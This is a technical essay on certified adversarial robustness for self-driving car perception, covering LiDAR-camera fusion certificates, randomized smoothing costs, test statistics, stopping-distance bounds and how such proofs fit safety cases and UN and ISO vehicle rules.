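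In an example with MVX-Net, a delayed LiDAR scan made the detector report a pedestrian who had left the camera's view. When the researchers delayed the camera instead, the detector again followed the LiDAR and did not report the pedestrian in the image. The same network had placed the box correctly at every angle and distance in the COMMIT tests, where the two sensors' inputs always matched, but those results don't carry over to mismatched inputs.

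Neither certificate addresses this attack. A delayed scan usually changes far more values than MMCert's budget allows, and COMMIT's set doesn't pair an image with a scan from a different moment. In principle, a certificate could treat the delay as a parameter, like the angle, by holding the image fixed and taking the scan from earlier and earlier moments. Such a certificate would correctly fail for a fast-moving car, because an old scan doesn't show where the car is now. The detector can't be relied on to prove that the scan is recent, so the network's security has to do it.

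### What two sensors can guarantee

Adding a camera loosens the LiDAR limit worked out earlier. The Waymo roof sensor records about 60 points on a car 60 metres away, so modifying 30 of them produces a scan halfway between a road with the car and one without it. The same car fills about 400 pixels in a camera image 1,242 pixels wide that covers 80 degrees. An attacker who can modify 30 points and 30 pixels can therefore produce the ambiguous scan but not an equally ambiguous image. In principle, a fused detector could be certified in cases where a LiDAR-only detector can't.

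MMCert can't take full advantage of this, because every pair of samples contains data from both sensors. If the attacker can rewrite the entire LiDAR input, every LiDAR sample is corrupt. A certificate is then possible only if k₂ is zero, which makes the system a camera-only detector.

No fusion method can protect against an attacker who can rewrite either sensor's data. Suppose the image shows a car and the scan shows an empty road. Either the car is real and the attacker erased it from the scan, or the road is empty and the attacker added the car to the image. The detector receives the same two inputs in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the wrong answer in one of them. Reporting every object that either sensor detects protects against missed cars but allows phantom cars. Requiring both sensors to agree has the opposite effect.

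A third sensor would break the tie by majority vote if each sensor can detect the car on its own and the attacker controls only one of them. Radar is an obvious candidate, but the five camera-radar models all rely mainly on the camera and use radar as supplementary evidence, so a vote between the sensors would need a different design.

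## What a certified accuracy figure means for a moving vehicle

A certified accuracy of 60% means that, for 60 of every 100 test inputs, the model's label is correct and is proven to stay correct under every change in a stated perturbation set. The figure cannot be interpreted without knowing that set. Randomized methods also attach a confidence level to the figure, and for detectors it depends on what counts as a correct detection. *COMMIT*, for example, reports both 100% and 0% for the same detector and turning car, because one figure counts confident detections and the other counts well-placed boxes.

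The model gets some of the other 40 inputs wrong even without an attack. It labels others correctly, but a change within the set would alter the label. The rest are robust, but the method can't prove it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* states as a general rule that a missing certificate does not imply vulnerability. Some inputs go uncertified only because the method subtracts a margin for sampling error, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* attributes part of the gap between certified and observed performance to this step.

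A certified accuracy of 60% does not imply a 40% failure rate, much less a 40% crash rate. The crash rate depends on how often the input changes covered by the certificate occur on the road, how long the resulting errors last and how the planner responds. Vehicles may also encounter changes that the certificate doesn't cover. Horváth and colleagues, whose smoothed ensembles set records for certified accuracy on ImageNet, warn that their results do not yet extend to realistic perturbations.

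### Two figures from a 2025 review

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness in Automated Driving Perception*, review certified methods for images and point clouds, comparing their clean accuracy, certified accuracy and how much computation they require. In the abstract, they expect that certified fusion models may withstand attacks on several sensors with a certified accuracy above 60%. They also write that randomized smoothing scales to large datasets with a clean accuracy loss of at most 12%. The abstract doesn't name the perturbation sets or studies behind these figures, but published experiments give some idea of when each figure holds.

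*COMMIT* reports the closest match for fusion. When the distance to the car ahead varied between 10 and 15 metres, the fusion detector CLOCs had certified detections in 38 of 62 scenes (61.29%). With so few scenes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 73%. For well-placed boxes, the figure was 48.39%, and the other fusion detectors' scores in the same tests ranged from 0% to 85.48%. In these tests a simulated car moves and both sensors record the movement consistently, which is a much milder threat than an attacker who corrupts both sensors' data. Fusion can therefore exceed 60% certified accuracy for a particular detector, criterion and test set, but it doesn't do so in general.

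The review's 12% figure fits only light smoothing. A standard ResNet-50, the type of network that Cohen and colleagues smoothed, labels about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Their smoothed version reached 67% at a noise level of σ = 0.25, a loss of nine percentage points, or 12% of the original accuracy, which may be where the review's figure comes from. At that noise level, even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.95. Larger radii need more noise, and the loss grows to 19 points at σ = 0.5 and 32 points at σ = 1. Across several training methods that Horváth and colleagues list at σ = 1, the smoothed networks correctly label between 39% and 48% of unattacked images.

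A denoiser in front of the classifier reduces the loss of accuracy. The loss was larger for object detectors, which are closer to what a vehicle needs. Median smoothing, for example, reduced YOLOv3's average precision by about a third.

### Certificates computed before deployment

Engineers can compute certificates on a test set before they release the software, but each certificate covers only one recorded input and its altered versions. A scan from the road is a new input. If the car ahead is 30 centimetres farther away than in the recording, nearly every point on it has different coordinates, and the recorded scan's certificate usually doesn't apply. For road use, the test results provide only a statistical estimate of the share of similar inputs that would also pass.

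The size of the test set limits this estimate. If all 62 independent scenarios pass, the true pass rate is at least 0.05^(1/62), or about 95.3%, at 95% confidence, so up to about one in 21 similar scenarios could still fail. A single failure among the 62 would lower the bound to about 92.6%. The table shows how many scenarios must pass without a failure to support a higher rate.

| Independent scenarios, all passed | Pass rate supported at 95% confidence |
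|---|---|
| 62 | 95.3% |
| 300 | 99.0% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% |
| 3,000,000 | 99.9999% |

The scenarios must also be independent and resemble the traffic the vehicle will meet. The 62 scenes in *COMMIT* come from 15 positions in one simulated town, with different car colours and surroundings. If scenes from the same position always pass or fail together, there are only 15 independent tests, and a perfect score supports a rate of just 82%.

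Larger test sets require a lot of computation for methods that cover a range of angles. *COMMIT* needs 600,000 detector runs to certify one scene against rotation, so 3,000 scenes would take 1.8 billion. At 100 runs a second, one processor would need about 208 days.

*COMMIT* points out that this computation happens before deployment, and describes the smoothed detector as efficient afterwards. But the certificates apply only to the smoothed detector, so the vehicle has to use that detector on the road. Even without computing certificates, it has to run the base model on many noisy copies of every frame to obtain each bounding box.

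### Certificates computed on the road

The alternative is to compute a new certificate for every frame while driving. Such a certificate applies to the scene ahead, but it proves only that the output is stable. The table shows how often a stable label is wrong, using ImageNet results from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* for ordinary randomized smoothing at σ = 0.5.

| Radius | Images certified | Certified and correct | Share of certificates for a wrong label |
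|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 60.0% | 24% |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 10% |

At a radius of 0.14, one certificate in five is for a wrong label. Researchers can exclude these cases from certified accuracy because they know the true labels. A vehicle has no true labels for the road ahead, so its software can only count certificates, as in the second column. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, many of them easy to confuse, so a network that only has to tell cars from pedestrians would probably do better.

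On these unattacked images, labels with larger radii are wrong less often, but an attacker can break this pattern. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. An image that an attacker has already altered can therefore have a certificate too. Their example is a useless classifier that returns the same label with 75% probability for every input. At σ = 0.5, smoothing would certify all its answers with a radius of about 0.34.

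A certificate computed on the road can guarantee that an attack didn't change the label the software gave a scan. Suppose an attacker can change a scan by at most r, and the software certifies the scan it receives with a radius larger than r. The unaltered scan then lies inside the certified set, so the software would have given it the same label.

To rule out an effect of added or deleted points, a vehicle needs to certify the received scan against the opposite change. If an attacker has added 30 false points, the original scan is the received scan with those points removed, so the vehicle needs a certificate against 30 deletions. With PointGuard, 2,048 received points and subsets of 16, the winning label must lead the vote by more than 21 percentage points. Certifying a clean scan against 30 additions before deployment requires a lead of more than 26 percentage points.

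Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate rules out any effect from an attacker whose limit is known. Their conclusion that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable, actionable information a certification method currently provides therefore seems too strict. Missing certificates are also hard to act on when they are common. At a radius of 0.14, 30% of the ImageNet images had none. At that rate, a camera taking ten frames a second would produce 10,800 uncertified frames an hour, and a vehicle can't brake for all of them. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to rule out changes that won't work, which narrows their search, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

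### False certificates per hour

For a method based on random votes, an error probability of 0.001 per certificate allows up to 36 false certificates an hour at ten frames a second with one certificate per frame, or 360 with ten certified objects per frame. *COMMIT* uses 95% confidence for its tests before deployment, which would raise the limit for one certificate per frame to 1,800 an hour.

In a false certificate, the stated radius is larger than the true one, so some change within the perturbation set could alter the output, though the label itself may be correct. To exploit this, an attacker has to find such a change for that frame. If the vehicle only checks for a preset radius, the number of false certificates should stay well below the limit, because sampling error matters mainly for frames whose true radius is just under the preset one.

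Reducing the error probability shrinks the certified radius only slightly. One false certificate per 1,000 hours corresponds to an error probability of about 3 in 100 million. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering the error probability from 0.001 to this level reduces the radius from about 1.90 to 1.79. With 1,000 unanimous votes, the radius falls from 1.23 to 1.06.

In the PointCert paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that probabilistic guarantees are insufficient for security-critical applications that classify point clouds frequently. The calculation above weakens that argument. A deterministic method avoids false certificates altogether, but a randomized one can make them very rare for a modest loss of radius. The number of queries is a much harder problem.

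### Fitting the computation into 100 milliseconds

A sensor that records ten frames a second leaves 100 milliseconds to process each one. If a method queries a detector 1,000 times per frame and each query takes 20 milliseconds, running them one after another takes 20 seconds. Finishing in time would require 200 processors working in parallel.

PointCert takes up to 0.51 seconds for a single benchmark object, during which a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers 8.5 metres. An object on the road has far fewer points, so the software would have fewer groups to classify, but a scan may contain dozens of objects. Extra processors can keep up with the sensor by taking turns on successive scans, but each result still takes just as long to arrive.

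*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still reports that a certificate typically requires tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples. Horváth and colleagues' adaptive method starts with 100 samples and, as long as the result is undecided, draws another 1,000, then 10,000 and finally 120,000. In one CIFAR-10 test at a radius of 0.25, 75% of images needed only the first 100 samples, and the average was about 4,900. But 3% went through every stage and needed more than 130,000. At a radius of 0.75, 10% reached the last stage.

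This saving helps in a laboratory, where the average computing time per input determines the total. A vehicle must process each frame by a deadline, so the slowest cases determine how much hardware it needs. These are the cases with a close vote, and on the road they would probably include distant or half-hidden objects. The software could stop at the deadline and report no certificate, but then it would often lack one for these cases, where a certificate matters most.

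*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reduces the cost for every input with a method called ProxC:

1. Before deployment, compute the full smoothing certificate for a few hundred unlabelled examples (200 to 500 in the experiments).
2. Run the network on noisy copies of these examples and choose a threshold for its confidence score. The threshold has to be high enough that inputs without a full certificate rarely exceed it.
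3. On each new input, run the network on one noisy copy and approve the input if the score is above the threshold.

The approval takes one pass, and the label still comes from a vote among 50 noisy copies, so the total is 51 passes instead of 2,000. The table compares ProxC on ImageNet with full smoothing and with LipNeXt, the deterministic network described earlier.

| Method | Passes per image | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy at 0.14 | What the guarantee allows |
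|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 2,000 | 60.0% | 56.1% | A false certificate with probability 0.001 |
| ProxC | 51 | 56.8% | 48.5% | False approvals for up to 5% of inputs, on average |
| LipNeXt | 1 | 57.0% | 41.2% | No false certificates |

(For smoothing and ProxC, the third column counts only correct images that the method also certifies or approves at radius 0.)

ProxC loses more certified accuracy at larger radii. The figure falls from 47.6% to 28.0% at a radius of 0.5, and the paper reports no result for this network at 0.75. ProxC can also serve as a filter, with the full certificate run only on inputs it rejects. This certifies the same share of inputs as full smoothing but takes an average of 829 passes at a radius of 0.14, and the saving shrinks as the radius grows.

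The 5% limit applies to inputs that the software approves even though an attack has changed their label. If someone attacked every frame, the limit would allow 1,800 such approvals an hour. It is an average over all inputs, so the errors may be concentrated in one class. If pedestrians made up 3% of the inputs, the software could wrongly approve every one of them without breaking the guarantee. The paper acknowledges that the risk can exceed 5% for rare classes, and it requires calibration examples that resemble the inputs met in use. It recommends the method for applications that can tolerate these errors, such as auditing datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

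*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports speed-ups of up to 494 times on two small computers, the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano and the Raspberry Pi 4. An ordinary certificate takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network, so the largest speed-up would cut the time to that of roughly 20 to 200 passes. The method works with networks trained without noise, so it avoids the loss of clean accuracy that training with noise can cause.

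However, its certificates depend on a linear approximation of the network, and its confidence bound doesn't account for the error in that approximation. The derivation assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise vector added to an ImageNet image is typically a hundred times as long as the certified radius. Anyone relying on this method in a vehicle would need separate evidence that the approximation holds for the vehicle's own network.

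### Why an average hides the hardest objects

A single certified accuracy figure can hide a class with no certificates. Suppose a test set contains 800 cars and 200 pedestrians, and a method certifies 75% of the cars and none of the pedestrians. Its certified accuracy is 60%. A method that certifies 60% of each class has the same score, but only the second method gives any guarantee for pedestrians.

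Distance has a similar effect, because nearby objects are easier to certify. If most objects in the test set are close, the average looks good even if the method certifies nothing beyond 40 metres. At 100 km/h, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop, excluding any delay, so its software has to detect an obstacle from at least that far away. Engineers would therefore need certified recall for each class and distance band, with the number of test objects in each.

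*Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) criticises most robustness research for testing single frames with a single field of view. Such tests leave out the difference between medium-range and long-range sensing and the continuity between frames.

Consecutive frames tend to fail together because the same poster, rain and distant pedestrian are usually present in all of them. Suppose a camera records ten frames per second and 40% of frames lack a certificate. If frames were independent, all ten in a given second would lack one with a probability of about 0.0001, or about once in two and a half hours. In the extreme case where all ten always share the same result, 40% of seconds would pass without a single certificate, even though the average per frame is the same.

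The same dependence makes long recordings weaker evidence. Suppose a drive has 3,000 certified frames and no failures. If each object stays in view for 50 frames and those frames pass or fail together, the recording contains only 60 independent tests. It then supports a rate of about 95%, rather than the 99.9% that 3,000 independent frames would support.

### How tracking and planning change the effect of an error

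Most driving software passes detections to a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames into the path of one object. A typical tracker waits for several detections before it accepts a new object, and keeps an accepted object for a short time after the detector loses it. The planner therefore still receives a tracked pedestrian whom the detector misses for one frame, but not a false object detected in only one frame.

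The same rules can prolong an error. If an attack hides a pedestrian from the beginning, the tracker has no existing track to maintain. If an attack creates a phantom object for long enough that the tracker accepts it, the tracker keeps it after the attack stops. Waiting three frames for confirmation also delays the response to real objects by 0.3 seconds, in which a vehicle at 60 km/h travels 5 metres.

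Certificates for individual frames can sometimes be combined into one for the tracker. Suppose the tracker accepts an object after any three detections in five frames. If at least three of those frames have a certificate that the detector finds the object, no perturbation in the set can reduce the number of detections below three. For the object to be accepted, the tracker must also link the three boxes correctly, which requires a bound on their positions, and an attacker must not be able to confuse the tracker with extra boxes. Certificates for the real object don't rule out extra boxes.

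Delays also occur without attacks. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, describe how bad weather and hidden objects lead to perception errors and to late detection and classification. Because the vehicle keeps moving, a late detection leaves the planner less distance in which to react.

The planner's response determines how much harm a false detection does. Braking at 6 metres per second squared for a false detection that lasts one frame would slow the vehicle by about 2 km/h. If the false detection lasted a second, the vehicle would slow by 22 km/h, which could cause a rear-end collision.

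### From a detection certificate to a stopping distance

*Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) leaves open what certified perception implies for the whole vehicle and whether a certificate could cover the system from end to end. Cullen and colleagues mention certified methods for reinforcement learning, where a model chooses actions instead of labels, but a guarantee about an action doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will avoid a collision.

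A simple calculation shows what a bound for braking would require. Assume that a stationary car blocks the lane, and that a certificate guarantees its detection at every distance up to D. The vehicle can stop in time if

D ≥ v·t + v²/(2a) + e

Here v is the vehicle's speed, t is the delay from when the sensor records the car until the brakes act, a is the deceleration, and e is the largest amount by which the predicted box can overestimate the distance to the car.

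Under a certificate for an IoU of at least 0.5, the worst permitted box covers only the far half of the parked car. If the car is 4.8 metres long, it appears to begin 2.4 metres farther away than it does, so e is 2.4 metres. The table uses this value and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, which assumes a dry road. The last column gives the estimated number of points the Waymo roof sensor would record on the rear of the car at the distance in the second column.

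| Speed | Certified distance needed, 0.5 s delay | Certified distance needed, 1 s delay | LiDAR points on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 12 m | 17 m | about 1,300 |
| 50 km/h | 25 m | 32 m | about 320 |
| 100 km/h | 81 m | 94 m | about 30 |
| 130 km/h | 129 m | 147 m | about 12 |

The distance tests in *COMMIT* ran from 10 to 15 metres. A certificate that covered every distance up to 15 metres would support a speed of about 35 km/h with a delay of 0.5 seconds, or 28 km/h with a delay of one second. At 100 km/h, an extra half second of computing time adds 14 metres to the distance that the certificate has to cover.

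At 100 km/h and above, the car has too few LiDAR points for a useful certificate against published spoofing attacks, so a camera would have to supply the missing evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the tracker keeps the certified box, that the planner brakes for it immediately, and that the certificate holds in every frame until the vehicle stops. If the car ahead is moving, a further assumption is needed about how hard it can brake.

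Even when all these conditions hold, the result rules out only collisions with the car ahead caused by a missed or misplaced box. Preventing unnecessary braking requires a separate bound on false detections. Waiting for three frames before braking would filter out brief false detections, but at 100 km/h the 0.3-second delay adds another 8 metres to the certified distance.

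## Using a certificate in a safety case and for approval

A robustness certificate is a proof about a model. The vehicle industry also uses "certification" to mean approval, which is a regulator's permission to put a vehicle on the road. In January 2026, a representative of the carmakers' association OICA welcomed the draft UN rules for automated driving systems (ADS) and called them "the ADS certification basis", according to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules.

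Approval procedures differ between countries. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), EU authorities test and approve a vehicle before it can go on sale, while manufacturers in the United States "self-certify", declaring that their vehicles comply with the rules. Neither procedure involves a mathematical proof about a neural network, and robustness certificates are neither necessary nor sufficient for an authority to approve a vehicle.

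### Where a certificate fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence intended to show that a vehicle is acceptably safe in a stated operating domain. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system may drive, such as area, road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering company that drew up a safety process for low-speed automated vehicles, says the argument must also explain why the evidence is complete enough to support the claims.

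The claims in a safety case form a tree. The top claim might be "this shuttle is acceptably safe on the roads of this business park". That depends partly on the claim that the shuttle stops for obstacles, which in turn depends partly on the claim that an attacker with a laser can't prevent it from stopping. A certificate is evidence for this last claim, which also needs evidence that real attacks stay within the perturbation set and that the rest of the vehicle responds correctly to the certified output.

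Different companies may hold these pieces of evidence. Under HORIBA MIRA's proposal, the manufacturer submits a safety case for the system and the operator submits another for its deployment. A certificate would go into the manufacturer's safety case, but only the operator can show that the roads match the certificate's assumptions. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) warns that no single organisation is currently responsible for ensuring that all the parts work together to prevent harm.

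### What the standards cover

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian in poor light. It attributes these hazards to gaps in the specification or to insufficient performance. It excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use and leaves cybersecurity threats to other documents. A certificate against rain or a small calibration error could therefore support an argument under ISO 21448, but a certificate against injected LiDAR points belongs in the cybersecurity argument.

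That argument usually follows ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity engineering standard under which manufacturers identify threats and rate how feasible each attack is. In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, manufacturers need a cybersecurity management system to get approval. A certificate could help show that an attack below a certain size has no effect, but the feasibility rating has to come from experiments on the sensor.

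ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. It does not cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so manufacturers largely choose their own evidence. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, covers the safety case in more detail and lists topics the case should address, but it also leaves much of the choice of evidence to the manufacturer.

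ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), is the standard closest to this subject, though it covers AI in general and isn't specific to vehicles. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. Its contents list names four properties, and the first two correspond to certificates described earlier. Stability means the output stays the same throughout a set of inputs, as in a certificate for a label. Sensitivity concerns how far the output can vary, as in a bound on a box's position. Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output. Reachability concerns the network's behaviour over many steps in an environment, which is closer to what a collision guarantee would need.

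| Document | Status in October 2026 | Place of formal robustness proofs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022; ISO opened a working draft of the second edition in July 2026 | Possible evidence for hazards without an attacker |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Possible evidence; the scope prescribes no method |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in August 2023 and still current | The subject of the standard |
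| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Possible evidence in the safety case |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted in June 2026; each country decides how to apply it | Possible evidence in the safety case |

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, governments at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UNECE body, adopted the same rules for self-driving cars under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition (*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, AFP report in The Korea Herald).

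The version for the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will enter into force around the end of January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator.

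Both versions require an audited safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. According to UNECE's session reports, they rely more on these than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. The January draft requires the system to detect and respond to objects and events relevant to driving but, as Sidley notes, sets no numerical performance requirements and prescribes no technology. A manufacturer may therefore submit certificates as evidence, but approval wouldn't require them, and no particular certified accuracy would be enough to secure it.

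UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. An amendment in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), proposed two weeks before the vote, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain. *COMMIT* certified detectors on simulated images and scans, so anyone submitting such a certificate would have to show that the simulator reproduces what the real sensors record when a car turns.

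For the next phase, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 to regulate AI through a management system that covers data, development, validation and monitoring, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. This would avoid AI tests for individual products and repeated approval of updated models. It would also make a compulsory robustness proof less likely. A certificate doesn't carry over to a retrained network, because the network's votes may change, so manufacturers would need an internal rule to recompute the certificate after each update.

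Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles the whole driving task. Certificates for object boxes might not apply to such a system, because it doesn't have to produce boxes. A proof would have to cover the steering and braking commands instead. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on the safety case. Comments are open until July 2027.

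### Evidence in operators' safety cases

Robotaxi and self-driving lorry companies have published outlines of their safety cases, but not all the evidence behind them. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, organised its 2021 framework around the claims that its vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. A certificate against sensor attacks would fit under "resilient". Waymo says it examines hazards in the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. It uses hazard analysis, simulation, track tests and road driving, and compares its vehicles' crash rates with those of human drivers.

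Crash rates are strong evidence of how safe a fleet is in the traffic it has already encountered, but we can learn little from them about spoofing if nobody has attacked the fleet. Certificates could provide some of the missing evidence if the perturbation set is large enough to include spoofing attacks.

### A sample claim

A hypothetical shuttle drives at up to 15 km/h through a business park and often meets steam from heating vents. Its front LiDAR sensor, which has the same point density as Waymo's roof sensor, scans a corridor 8 metres long. A PointGuard classifier samples 16 points at a time from the corridor and votes on whether they come from an obstacle or something harmless, such as steam. The shuttle drives on only if "harmless" wins the vote with a certificate, or if the corridor contains fewer than 16 points, in which case the software treats it as empty.

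| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | No attack in the perturbation set makes the shuttle drive on if the classifier would have labelled the unaltered scan "obstacle". |
| Perturbation set | The attacker adds, deletes or modifies up to 120 points per scan, in any mixture. |
| Operating domain | Level private roads, up to 15 km/h, no rain, snow or fog. |
| Objects and distances | Cars, adults and children up to 8 metres ahead that return at least 136 points. |
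| Confidence | Each certificate has an error probability of at most one in a million. On unaltered scans, the classifier mistakes an object for steam in at most 1% of encounters, at 95% confidence for each class. |
| Assumptions | The sensor's pulse fingerprinting limits an attacker to 120 points. The sensor points in its recorded direction. The brakes act within one second and slow the shuttle by 3 metres per second squared. |
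| Monitor | If the software has no certificate for "harmless" in time, the shuttle stops. |

Because the software certifies the scan it receives, a certified "harmless" label means that the unaltered scan would have received the same label. The attacker can't make an object disappear either, because removing 120 of 136 points leaves 16, which is enough for a vote. Under the stated assumptions, the shuttle needs about 7.1 metres to stop from 15 km/h, so the 8-metre corridor is long enough.

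### How an assessor would challenge it

An assessor would probably start by comparing the limit of 120 points with known attacks. The limit covers the 113 points that Sato and colleagues could inject into a sensor with fingerprinting, but not their later removal attack. A car 8 metres away returns about 3,250 points and fits within that attack's 20-degree window. At the measured removal rate of 96%, the car would lose about 3,120 points, 26 times the limit. The assessor could accept the claim for the injection attack but not for removal, so the manufacturer would need another safeguard against removal, such as a jamming detector supported by its own evidence.

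A less obvious weakness of the operating domain is that the corridor starts at a fixed height above the road, which works only on level ground. On a slope, the software would have to estimate the road surface from the scan. A few false points could then tilt the estimate and move hundreds of genuine points into or out of the corridor, changing the classifier's input by far more than 120 points. The certificate would not cover this attack, even though the attacker had stayed within the limit.

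The number of LiDAR points that objects return also needs checking. A child one metre tall and 30 centimetres wide returns about 360 points at 8 metres, well above the minimum of 136. A child half hidden behind a parked van may return fewer than that minimum, in which case the claim doesn't cover that child. An assessor would ask how often this happens in the business park and which other part of the system handles it.

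The 1% error rate on unaltered scans matters much more than the error probability set by the certificates' confidence level. At ten scans a second, an error probability of one in a million allows at most one false certificate in about 28 hours on average. To support the 1% rate, the manufacturer would need 300 independent encounters for each class without a mistake. If the shuttle met 20 obstructing cars a day, that rate would allow one failure every five days, even without an attacker. A separate camera check could reduce this, but the steam that interferes with the LiDAR may also hide the car from the camera.

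The monitor is safe but could make the shuttle hard to use. With 1,000 votes per scan, no cloud of fewer than about 2,950 points can get a certificate against 120 changes, and a steam cloud with 3,250 points needs at least 982 votes for "harmless". The shuttle would therefore stop for all thin steam, and anyone who injected 16 points could stop it too. The assessor might ask why the shuttle needs a classifier, since a rule that stops for any 16 points in the corridor is simpler and protects against the same attack. The classifier's only advantage is letting the shuttle drive through dense steam.

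An operator who tires of the stops may want to lower the limit or ignore the monitor. In-service monitoring should reveal this, for example by recording how often the shuttle stops when it has no certificate. But to use this rate as a safety indicator, a manufacturer has to show that the rate predicts danger. The European Commission has presented such a test for another indicator, the distance to the vehicle in front. According to GlobalAutoRegs, that distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

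### How much weight a certificate deserves

The case for certificates is strongest when an attacker has too many options to test. There are more than 10²²¹ ways to choose 120 of 3,250 points, before even deciding where to move them. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these options, but a valid certificate covers them all. Buxbaum and Kever, writing about AI safety components under EU law rather than vehicles in particular, also argue that traditional safety assurance is insufficient for such systems.

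The argument against relying on certification is that certificates often cover much smaller perturbations than published attacks use. A manufacturer with a limited budget may reduce risk more by making the sensor harder to spoof, adding a different kind of sensor and testing the whole vehicle in difficult scenarios. These measures can also help with failures that no perturbation set describes, such as delayed data or a planner that reacts badly to a correct bounding box.

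A proof also adds little when the set of perturbations has only one parameter. For a sensor rotation of up to half a degree in either direction, engineers can test every hundredth of a degree in about a hundred runs per scene. Certificates therefore add most for attacks on individual points, but the certified perturbation sizes are also smallest for these attacks.

On this evidence, sensor hardening should come first, because it determines whether a certificate of realistic size is possible. In the sample claim, the limit of 120 points comes from measurements of the sensor, and the proof is relevant only as long as that limit holds. An assessor can give the certificate full weight against attacks below the limit and none against larger ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's working group on AI is drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles that includes a passage on "confidence through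 multiple sources of evidence". For the shuttle, those sources would have to include repeated attacks on the actual sensor, since a new removal technique could invalidate the claim even if the software doesn't change.
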